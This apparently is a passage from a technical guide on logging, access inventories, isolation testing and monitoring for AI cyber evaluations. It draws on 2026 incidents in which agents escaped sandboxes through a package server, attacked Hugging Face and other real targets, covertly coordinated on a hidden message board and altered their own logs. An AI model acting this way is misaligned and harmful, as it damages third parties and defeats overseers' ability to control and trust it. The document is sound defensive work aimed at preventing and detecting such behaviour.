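Inspect shows how much of this configuration software can record without anyone's help. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a guide for users, the framework writes a log every time someone evaluates a task. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the technical reference, lists the fields. The main ones for identifying what was tested are:

| Subject | What Inspect records automatically | What somebody has to add |
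|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, any custom server address and arguments, any switch to a fallback model | The exact weights, their training, whether anyone has kept them |
| Safeguards | Approval rules and monitors set up in Inspect | Filters and hidden instructions on the provider's side |
| Sampling and reasoning | The generation settings that the evaluators chose | The provider's defaults for the rest |
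| Budgets | Limits on messages, tokens, turns, time and cost, and which limit stopped the run | The cause, if something outside Inspect killed the run |
| Harness | Code version, software package versions, sandbox type and configuration file | Any code changes that nobody had saved to the project's history |
| Parallel copies | The maximum number of runs at once in this evaluation | Agents in other evaluations on the same infrastructure |
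| Scorer | Its name and settings, each score, later corrections | Whether its rules and answer key are right |

The model field is the weakest because it holds only a name. If a provider replaces the weights behind that name, the logs will not show the change. Inspect also stores the request IDs that many providers assign, so a provider that has kept its own records could look up a particular call. If the scorer is a model, its name has the same weakness.

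If someone changes a limit during an evaluation, Inspect's log keeps the original value and adds the new one, with the time and the person who made the change. A reviewer who had only the launch settings would have the wrong budget for every run after that point. When someone corrects a score, the log also keeps the old score beside the new one. It stores the code version and a "dirty" flag, which indicates that the evaluators' copy contained uncommitted changes or extra files. The flag does not show what the changes were, so evaluators should commit all their code before a high-risk run.

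By default, Inspect stores the raw requests to the model and its raw replies only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. UK AISI says this is because of the cost of storage. The raw request is the best evidence of what the model received, including the tool definitions, so storing every call seems worth the extra cost for a high-risk test. One command-line option turns this on.

The log can also hold the information in the right-hand column of the table. Inspect has a free-form metadata field where evaluators can enter the fingerprint of the weights, the training variant and the status of each safeguard. The field is optional, so whoever approves the run should check that evaluators have filled it in.

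Reviewers should also ask for the original log file. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent, an analysis tool made by Transluce. Transluce explains that its converter turns each Inspect run into a Docent record and, where details of the run and the whole evaluation overlap, gives priority to those of the run. That is sensible for analysis, but a reviewer needs both sets of details to know how the evaluators launched the test.

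### Whether anyone can still run the model

Inspect can export the configuration of an old run as a file and launch a new run from it. A reviewer can repeat the experiment this way only if the model still exists and they are allowed to use it. Neither the outside investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers had access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident.

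OpenAI had locked down the model's weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, before the investigators arrived on 29 July. OpenAI lists these measures as part of its initial response, and the security reasons are fairly clear. On 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's machines and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys. An intruder with that access might have been able to copy the weights or start new agents. OpenAI also had good reason to keep people from running a model that had just broken into another company. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

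But the lock-down left questions that transcripts alone could not answer. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to hide their reasoning, which laid out the whole scheme where the supposed checker could have read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training that nobody grades its reasoning, or may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. With access to the model, they could have removed the paper from its context and checked whether its behavior changed. Anthropic still had the models from its incidents, and re-running them led it to withdraw its first explanation.

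GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the investigators, but it is a poor substitute because its training was different. A reviewer would want to measure the effect of that training, among other things.

Locking the model away in July was reasonable, but keeping it locked away permanently would not be. Much resampling only requires the model to write text, without anything carrying out its commands, so it could run on an isolated machine with no tools or network. Some risk of theft would remain whenever someone decrypted the weights, but that risk seems acceptable for a serious incident if the developer controls the machine and the reviewer never handles the files.

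The record should state whether the checkpoint still exists, who holds the keys, when the developer may delete it, and who can approve a re-run and under what conditions. The harness and scorer should be kept for as long as the model. An outside organisation that runs the test through the developer's servers has no copy of the model, so the two should agree on these terms before the first run. A complete list of checkpoints would also help with security. OpenAI did not find and shut down one little-used checkpoint from the same family until 29 July, six days after it had reported the rest locked.

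## Access and resources: what was granted and what was reachable

The same model in the same harness can be harmless in one environment and dangerous in another, depending on what it can connect to and use. The record of each run therefore needs to list what the agent could access. The list should include accounts, other agents and people as well as network addresses, because agents made use of all of these in 2026. The examples in this table come from incident reports by Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI.

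| Kind of access | What to write down | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network destinations | Every address the agent could reach, directly or through another service | An Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet |
| Credentials | What each one opens, who else has it, when it expires | OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
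| Accounts | Those the evaluators supplied, and whether the agent could open more | Mythos 5 registered an email address and used it to open a PyPI account |
| Shared services | Who else uses each service, and what the service itself can reach | OpenAI's agents left one another messages on the package server |
| Compute | Machines and limits, plus any outside machine that would run the agent's code | OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through someone else's cloud container |
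| Money | Any budget, card or credit | Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, without success |
| Running time | Limits on time and tokens | The longer OpenAI's agents could work, the likelier they were to join the message board |
| Other agents | Which runs overlapped, and where more than one agent could write | AISI agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind |
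| People | Anyone the agent could email, message or ask for approval | An AISI agent sent messages and files to real people |

### Four sets to keep apart

For every item in the inventory, a reviewer has to know four things:

- T: whether the evaluators told the agent that it had this access
- G: whether they meant to grant it
- R: whether the agent could in fact reach it
- U: whether the agent used it

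G is the set of items inside the intended boundary, R is the set the agent could reach, and U is the set it used. Items in R but not in G (R − G) are unintended exposure, even if the agent never notices them. Each item in U but not in G (U − G) is a crossing of the boundary.

Suppose an agent has to break into a practice web server and find a flag in a database behind it. The evaluators tell it about the web server, a package server for installing tools and a copy of a manual. They don't mention the database, because finding it is part of the task. Somebody forgets to load the manual, and a mistake in the firewall leaves two other systems within the agent's reach.

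| Destination | Told (T) | Granted (G) | Reachable (R) | Used (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice web server | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Package server | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy of the manual | yes | yes | no | no |
| Practice database | no | yes | yes | no |
| Another team's file store | no | no | yes | no |
| Public code-sharing site | no | no | yes | yes |

Here the agent could reach two resources it had not been granted (R − G), the file store and the code-sharing site, but it used only the code-sharing site (U − G). Evaluators who looked only for crossings would block that site and leave the file store open for the next run. The database was granted but not mentioned in the prompt (in G but not in T), so a reviewer who had only the prompt might mistake an attack on it for a crossing.

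An agent can use only what it can reach. If evaluators could remove access to everything that was reachable but not granted, no agent could exceed its granted access, whatever it was trying to do. If the logs record an agent using something missing from the list of reachable systems, the list was wrong. To establish what the agent used, a reviewer needs network records as well as transcripts, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recommends keeping both in enough detail to reveal a violation promptly.

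The agent may have gone to the code-sharing site to look for the missing manual, which is in G but not in R. Several of the real cases began in a similar way. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it found the real company with the same name. The research model that scanned 9,000 addresses had also failed to reach its target. At OpenAI, the first post on the message board in May came from an agent whose training task depended on a file it could not get. Evaluators should therefore check that the agent can reach everything it is supposed to reach and nothing else.

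### How the access arose

In Anthropic's case, internet access was not granted, but the open internet was reachable. The misunderstanding with Irregular caused this discrepancy, and neither company knew about the open connection until July. The earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed that month dates from April.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain why nobody noticed that the agent's machine could reach outside addresses. In the best-known scenario, the agent's instructions gave the invented company's name and the internal addresses where the agent should find it, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least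 one incident. A single attempt to connect to an outside address from the agent's machine would have revealed the problem immediately.

OpenAI intended its package server as a controlled channel for software, but agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to reach other parts of the internet. OpenAI calls such indirect routes "transitive paths". To work out R, evaluators therefore have to include everything an agent can reach through other systems, however many steps that takes.

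Sharing also made R larger. Many workloads used the same credentials for the package server, and these let agents write files as well as download packages, so agents could set up the message board in May without exploiting a security flaw. Restrictions also varied between workloads, and some had internet access through a controlled cache. The agent that posted the first note had reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file it was missing. If two runs can exchange files, each may be able to obtain whatever the other can reach. A run without internet access is therefore not fully isolated if it shares a server with a run that has it.

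### Why the boundary must cover kinds of action

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, so GitHub was in G. In one run, an agent used that access to try to get malicious code into a stranger's project, which AISI had not authorized. If the four sets contained only destinations, this incident would not appear in them, because U − G would be empty even for that run.

Each item in the sets should therefore pair a destination with a kind of action. AISI granted internet access so that agents could download tools, so "GitHub, download" is in G. "GitHub, open an account", "GitHub, submit code" and "GitHub, message a person" were in R but not in G. On this reading, all 122 runs had this exposure from the start, although only 10 led to a crossing. OpenAI's message board is another example, because the agents were allowed to install packages from the server but not to leave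 messages there.

The list of actions can be fairly short: reading, downloading, opening accounts, publishing, contacting people, running code on outside machines, spending money, and using credentials found along the way. Evaluators should fill it in before the run. An outsider could then use it to check AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions without relying on AISI's later judgement of what it had meant to allow.

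Limiting what an agent can do on a website is harder than limiting which websites it can reach. A firewall can block a website completely, but evaluators need software that inspects each request if they want to allow downloads and prevent posts. Even a read-only connection can carry information out, because an agent can put a message into the web address it requests. OpenAI found agents in training communicating in a similar way through a shared page. The record should therefore show which limits technical controls enforced and which depended on the agent's obedience. AISI now advises that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

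### Evidence that the environment was closed

A network diagram or a configuration file shows what somebody intended, so it is evidence about G. To get evidence about R, somebody has to try to get out. For each isolation test, the record should contain:

- who ran the test, and for which organisation
- the date and time, and the version of the environment
- the machine the test started from, and the permissions it had there
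- every route the tester tried, with the result for each
- who had to fix any failure, and who had to repeat the test after a change

The test has to run from the machine the agent will use, with the agent's permissions, because another computer in the same building may have different network rules. It should also include a connection that ought to work, such as the one to the model. Without this check, a tester could mistake a broken test script for a sealed network.

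A failed attempt to get out is evidence only about the route the tester tried. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, an agent reached a public website. The record should therefore list untested routes as unknown, not closed.

What an agent can reach also depends on how capable it is. If only a very capable agent can find a flaw in the sandbox, the systems behind that flaw are reachable for that agent but not for a weaker one. An isolation test with last year's model therefore cannot show that an environment will contain this year's. OpenAI now wants to use its own models to test its research environments regularly, because a small change elsewhere can reopen a route that was closed.

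Internal services need the same testing. In a separate experiment, UK AISI asked an agent in a sandbox with no outside connection to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings, identified the cloud provider, and worked out how the institute routes and authenticates its calls to models. A single request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate history of the institute's research. The researchers tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. An inventory of access should therefore include what the agent could learn, especially if it might later find a way to send that information out.

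### Who answers for an environment that a vendor built

Vendors often work under time pressure. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations for an evaluation and has about 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. When it designed the scenario, Irregular checked the invented company's name but missed the real website because few people knew of it. Irregular notes that a name can also become unsafe later, when someone registers it. It now plans to recheck its scenarios before each run and to document each environment's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

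Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good approach to repairs, but a reviewer still needs to know who should have tested the network. The record should name one person at the vendor who is responsible for the isolation test and one at the developer who examined and accepted the result. If the developer never received a result, the record should show that.

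A fault in a vendor's environment can also affect several developers. Irregular found that models from a few of its customers had targeted the same real website. If every run record included the version of the vendor's environment, then when one customer discovered a fault, the others could use the version to find their own affected runs.

The public accounts leave it somewhat unclear how far the fault extended. Irregular traces "the issue" to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of the three incidents it disclosed in July involved a different scenario. Irregular may be referring only to the company name that matched a real website. But if several scenarios had open internet access, the more serious mistake was in the network set-up, and better names would not have fixed it. A list of the scenarios with the network settings of each would settle the question.

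### The new rules on access

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published requirements for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The rules on access are:

- Cyber evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox.
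- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise it closely, and it has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. The test takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Every prompt states which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope. It gives the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.

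These rules would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, since a basic check would have found the open connection. The rule about wording is a useful backup if the check misses a connection. An agent told not to use the internet can still follow that instruction when it finds the network open, but an agent falsely told that there is no internet may conclude that whatever it has found is simulated.

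Using the model under test also accounts for the fact that a more capable agent can reach more. The test is still imperfect because the model may miss a route on one attempt and find it on another, so Anthropic wants partners to do this testing at length before evaluations that involve hundreds or thousands of runs. The connection to the model also needs particular attention, because UK AISI's experiment shows that an agent can learn a lot from the systems that handle its model calls.

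Anthropic allows exceptions for evaluations that need the internet. For unreleased models, it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. The company has resumed external cyber evaluations under these rules and follows them internally.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it reported that it had tightened its controls on internet access and could resume most of its evaluations. Staff must justify each grant of internet access. AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations at the time of the incident, and is now building them into its cyber ranges.

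OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, either directly or through other systems. When a workflow needs it, they can use a cached service instead. Separate controls around the sandbox and the wider computing cluster enforce these limits, so an agent that defeats one still faces the other. OpenAI is also trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

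### Do these tests need the real internet?

Evaluators have good reason to allow internet access, because real attackers use it to look up vulnerabilities, download tools and research their targets. Irregular argues that without controlled access, some scenarios are too unrealistic to show what an attacker could do with the model after its release. A developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI gave its agents open access for much the same reason.

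Willison was surprised that AISI had run its agents without any network sandboxing. Given that and the disabled cyber classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Open network access also makes it harder for an agent to tell where the exercise ends. In AISI's incident, the exercise network's record of recent address lookups included ordinary services such as GitHub. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often cited these lookups as evidence that the maintainer it was attacking belonged to the exercise. The lookups had no particular connection with the maintainer, and this was one of the model's two most common invalid arguments.

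Evaluators can supply much of what an agent needs without an open connection. They can install tools in advance, store copies of documentation and build imitation websites. But OpenAI's package server shows that even a controlled supply of software can give an agent a way out. Agents may also recognise imitations. For their later experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues used a simulator with no internet access to answer the agents' commands. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it was so aware of the simulation that they could not be confident in the results. If more models recognise imitations, tests in them will be less informative about how agents behave in the real world.

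The need for realism is a much stronger reason to let an agent read from the internet than to let it act there. An agent may need current documentation to show how well it can attack a practice server, but it doesn't need to open accounts or write to strangers. To measure whether an agent can deceive someone into approving malicious code, evaluators can recruit consenting participants. AISI's agents therefore had more access than the purpose of the test seems to have required. When evaluators grant internet access, the record should state what they expected the agent to do with it and why a stored copy or a simulated service would not have been enough.

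## The event log: completeness and integrity

A reviewer needs the event log to find out what an agent did, because an inventory of access lists only what it could have done. The event log consists of all the time-ordered records of a run: the transcript, the logs of the evaluators' machines, and the logs of networks and outside services. The reviewer has to know how much of the run the log covers (its completeness) and whether anyone has changed it (its integrity). The data that OpenAI gave to METR and Redwood Research in August 2026 had problems of both kinds, and the investigators measured some of them.

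### What each layer shows alone

| Layer | What it shows | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with raw chain of thought | What the model read, how it reasoned and what it tried to do | Everything the machines did, including programs the agent left running |
| Infrastructure logs | Logins, new accounts, processes and file changes on the evaluators' machines | Why an agent acted, or which agent it was if several share a login |
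| Network and third-party logs | Connections to the outside, and what reached other people's systems | Who was behind the traffic and what they wanted |

If an agent considers an action and decides against it, only the chain of thought will show this. Wijk and colleagues searched the Hugging Face transcripts for agents that had thought about alerting a human to the hacking. They found between three and six, none of which did so. The log must contain the full, raw chain of thought, because a summary could easily leave out such a brief thought.

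Transcripts also help show what an agent was trying to do. One agent submitted a malicious draft change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Someone with only Hugging Face's copy would have had to work out from the code that the description was false.

But a transcript covers only what passes between the model and the harness. One of OpenAI's agents started a background script that posted to the message board whenever a certain program ran, and a message from this script appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The harness may also pass on only part of a tool's output. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages. The log should therefore hold both the tool's full output and the version the model received.

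Infrastructure logs can reveal a break-in before anyone reads a transcript. When OpenAI's responders examined the package server on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. These showed that someone had taken administrator control. But because the credentials were shared, a login record alone could not have identified the agent responsible.

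Outside organisations hold the third layer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of these actions failed but together they gradually opened a way in. A log of only the successful actions would have omitted most of this evidence.

Hugging Face's log recorded what the attacking agents did but not whose they were. On 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared details and connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside platform, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the account used to store the files. Evaluators should therefore keep identifiers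 that an outsider might also have recorded, such as addresses, account names and fingerprints of credentials.

Network logs can also point to the wrong party. In one case, an agent had a public screenshot service load a page that fetched data from Hugging Face, and then read the data from the screenshot. A log of the agent's own connections would have led a reviewer to the screenshot service. The reviewer would also have needed the transcript to trace the data to its source.

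### The data from the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI supplied a copy, made on 20 July, of the part of the package server's cache that had served as the main message board. It held about 20 million files and directories. Agents began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of a listing, and about 1.2 million entries started that way. Roughly 87% of these were fragments of files, because agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Wijk and colleagues grouped the fragments into 5,855 files, of which 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted, and counted about 63,000 separate messages.

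They also checked the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher. A sample suggested that over 90% of these entries related to cheating on cyber tasks and less than 5% came from ordinary use of the server. The entries did not look like deliberate messages, so a search for messages alone would have missed this evidence about what the agents were trying to reach.

The copy covered one location. Agents had started a smaller board elsewhere on the server about five hours before the main board existed, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied part held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the server. The estimate seemed right to the investigators, but they did not check it carefully. It also excludes anything agents exchanged outside the server.

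OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, most very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators started with about 80 and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. A search like this mostly finds what the searchers already know about. In mid-August OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some already in the earlier set. This time it used a simpler rule, selecting ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main board. Another person could repeat this search and check the result, but the search would still miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

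The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. When a container reset, the transcript lost the agent's most recent activity. An unknown share of the transcripts ended before their runs did.

### Estimating how much was missing

The message board gave the investigators a list of agents' actions that was independent of the transcripts. They could pick a message at random and look for the transcript in which an agent wrote it. If they found none, either the transcript was missing or the search had failed.

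They first tried this on the set of 285 transcripts. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the sender of only three. OpenAI later found six with a more thorough search. OpenAI then sampled 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for failed searches. The investigators had been working with less than a third of the relevant activity, and would not have known this without the test.

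They repeated the test on the full set, with a new random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and an AI analyst to do the searching. The appendix to the report by Wijk and colleagues gives these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but the message came after its transcript ended | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that stretch | 2 |
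| Found the likely agent but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found a script that probably sent the message, but not when it did so | 1 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. The table lists seven messages with a known agent but no known action, while the text beside it gives six, so one message may appear twice. The investigators conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

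A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both figures. Suppose that a share *p* of all messages has no sender in the transcripts. The chance that a random sample of *n* messages includes none of these is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *n* = 100 and *p* = 3%, this is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. So if the investigators had found the sender of every sampled message, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 3% were missing. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

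In fact, they could not find one sender. The chance of at most one such message in the sample is

(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.7%, so the sample supports a claim that the dataset includes the senders of at least 95.3% of messages, with a best estimate of 99%. For exact actions, seven of the 100 were missing, so the upper bound is about 12.7%. The transcripts could contain as little as 87% of the activity on the board, although the best estimate is 93%. The investigators also estimated by a separate method that resets had erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which fits these results.

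These bounds account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the AI analyst. True coverage is lower if the analyst matched a message to the wrong agent, and higher if it overlooked the right one. Even 4.7% of 63,000 messages is nearly 3,000. A larger sample would narrow the range. If a sample of 300 messages had no missing senders, the upper bound would be 1%.

How complete a log needs to be depends on the claim a reviewer is checking. A reviewer can use a log with 5% of its entries missing to estimate how common a behaviour was, provided the gaps are random, but not to establish that no agent did a particular thing. Kirgis and colleagues say that a search for rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, should above all avoid missing a case. Even a thorough search will miss events that are not in the log.

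The gaps in this dataset may not have been random either. The investigators saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents had caused some of the resets by tampering with their own environment. If so, the agents that behaved worst may have lost more of their records than the others.

Evaluators can make such gaps visible by listing every run they launch and numbering the actions within each run. If a container resets, the harness should record the reset and keep the abandoned part of the log. Each run should end with an entry that gives the total number of actions and the time the container shut down. Wijk and colleagues lacked the information to determine whether some transcripts were cut short or the container had kept running after the agent finished, which a closing entry would have provided.

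Each run also needs an identifier that the harness attaches to every log entry. OpenAI's agents chose their own names on the board. For most of the investigation, the reviewers thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent.

### Why every action needs its own time

When agents influence one another, a reviewer has to know which one acted first. On 9 July, one agent warned others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had all gone silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. They did not confirm that the experiment was the cause, but the timing makes that quite plausible. If the clocks had differed by ten minutes, the log might not have shown this cluster.

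OpenAI told the investigators that there was not enough time or computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a web server. Many of these clues existed only because agents had internet access they were not supposed to have.

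Between two known times, the investigators assumed that every message in the transcript took equally long. If messages *a* and *b* have known times *t*(*a*) and *t*(*b*), the estimate for message *k* between them is

*t*(*k*) = *t*(*a*) + (*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) × (*t*(*b*) − *t*(*a*))

Suppose message 100 came at 10:00 and message 140 at 10:20. Message 110 is a quarter of the way between them, so interpolating by message number puts it at 10:05. But if the agent ran a 15-minute command just after message 100, and the other steps split the remaining five minutes equally, message 110 came at about 10:16.

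To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. At least some exact times therefore existed in OpenAI's systems, but retrieving them for over a thousand transcripts was difficult. Storing each time with its action from the start would have been much easier.

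Reviewers can put separate logs in order only if their clocks agree. If each clock may be wrong by up to a minute, nobody can tell from the times alone which of two events recorded less than two minutes apart came first. Messages provide a partial check, because an agent cannot read a message before another agent has written it. One event in the investigators' analysis appeared to predate the message board it was connected with. They suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or they had misclassified the event.

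For each action, the log should give the time the harness sent the command and the time the result came back, both in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). These times should come from the recording system, because an agent that controls its container may be able to change the clock there. At regular intervals, the evaluators should record how far the recording system's clock is from a reference clock. Numbering the entries in sequence preserves their order within a log even if the clock is wrong.

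Precise times can also clear up disagreements between published accounts. Fortune, using dates from Hugging Face, puts the start of the attack on 9 July. Wijk and colleagues put it on 11 July, after agents had found working credentials on the 10th. The two dates may refer to different events. If both organisations gave a time for each event, readers could see which event each date refers to.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

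Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although the changes they noticed were all small and obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different runs, which is possible because OpenAI's appears in a passage about training. Neither report explains the difference. A good enough alteration would leave no sign in the transcript, so a reviewer needs a second record to compare the transcript with.

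Agents could edit some log files inside their own containers, and often did. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, which a separate mechanism had recorded. The message board was less secure. Agents tried to edit or delete entries there, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed. But by 19 July agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package server, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators think significant changes to the board are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

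An agent can quickly gain access to systems that were out of its reach when an evaluation began. Agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around a sandbox by 9 July, ten days before they took over the cluster. A log stored on either would have been exposed by the end of the evaluation. The recording system should therefore run on separate infrastructure where the agent has no account. It should receive each entry immediately, rather than at the end of the run, so that earlier entries are already stored elsewhere if an agent breaks into the machine they came from.

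The log should also be append-only, which means that people can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. If someone finds a mistake, they add a correction. This rule has to apply to the evaluators' staff as well, since an outside reviewer cannot assume that they have not altered the log. Agents should not be able to read the log, because it may contain keys and code like those that let later agents back into OpenAI's package server.

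### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

An append-only rule depends on whoever runs the storage. A hash chain lets other people check whether they kept to it. A hash function, written H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. With a strong one such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each code depends on the new entry and on the previous code:

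h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, including its time and run identifier; h(i) is its code; and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Each code depends on all earlier entries, so changing an entry changes every code after it.

Consider a toy log with three entries, represented by the numbers 214, 530 and 118. Let H(h, e) be the last three digits of 31h + e, and start with h(0) = 1. The first entry's code is 31 × 1 + 214 = 245. The second gives 31 × 245 + 530 = 8,125, so its code is 125. The third gives 31 × 125 + 118 = 3,993, so its code is 993. Now suppose someone replaces the second entry with a harmless one, numbered 407.

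| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent downloads a package | 214 | 245 | 245 |
| 2. Agent contacts an outside server | 530, changed to 407 | 125 | 002 |
| 3. Agent submits the flag | 118 | 993 | 180 |

The third entry is the same as before, but its code has changed from 993 to 180. If the forger had deleted the second entry instead, the log would end in 713. A forger could easily get around this toy function by choosing a replacement whose number has the same last three digits. A strong hash function makes finding such a replacement practically impossible.

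A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate all the codes, making the false version consistent, with a final code of 180. Only someone who had kept the original code, 993, would notice. Evaluators should therefore send the latest code to an outside party, such as the future reviewer, every few minutes. The code reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, so the recipient can be someone who is not yet allowed to read it. Entries written since the last code was sent remain unprotected. A forger could also cut off the end of the log, since the first two entries alone form a valid chain, so evaluators have to send a final code after the closing entry.

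A chain can also allow for necessary deletions. If a run collects a stranger's personal data, the evaluators may have to erase it, and erasing part of a chained entry would make the check fail. They can avoid this by storing the sensitive text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. After they delete the text, the chain still shows that something was recorded and when.

A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check, adds evidence of who wrote an entry. OpenAI's agents began signing messages themselves on the morning of 13 July. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys, and they had signed 429 messages. In an evaluation, the recording system should sign the entries with a key that neither the agent nor the people running the test can use.

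A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the recording system receives a false account of what a command did, the chain will preserve that account. The chain also cannot prove that every action was recorded, because an action the harness missed has no code, and the codes around it will still match. To find errors like these, a reviewer has to compare layers, for example by checking that every connection in the network log corresponds to an action in some transcript. The investigators used this method with the sampled messages. It works best if different systems produce the two logs, so that one fault or one intruder is unlikely to affect both.

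A hash-chained log of every change to the package server, kept outside that server, could have settled whether agents edited the board on 19 July. It would not have supplied the missing times, recovered the stretches that resets erased or completed the transcripts that stopped early. These ordinary gaps made far more work for the investigators than any known tampering did. Evaluators who cannot do everything at once should therefore start with a separate recording system that times and numbers every action and keeps its entries through a reset. They can add the hash chain later with little extra storage, since a SHA-256 hash adds only 32 bytes to each entry.

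## Monitoring and stopping conditions

An event log can limit the damage from a run only if a person or a program reads it while there is still time to act. In all three of the 2026 cases, agents acted on outside systems for days or longer before the evaluators realised it. To find out why, a reviewer needs to know what the evaluators were watching and what they did when something looked wrong. For each run, the record should contain:

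- every monitor, with its version and instructions, and whether it could read the agent's reasoning, commands and network traffic
- the share of runs it covered, and how long after an action it would normally raise an alert
- whether it could block an action or end a run, or could only alert someone
- the conditions for stopping, written down before the run
- who could stop the run, and when they were on call
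- every alert, with the decision that people took on it and their reason
- the reason the run ended

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The technical report from OpenAI gives enough dates to reconstruct how its staff handled the warnings before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | 46 before |
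| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 before |
| 4 July | Heavy agent traffic made the package server unavailable | 7 before |
| 5 July | Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in and took the server offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | 4 before |
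| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 after |
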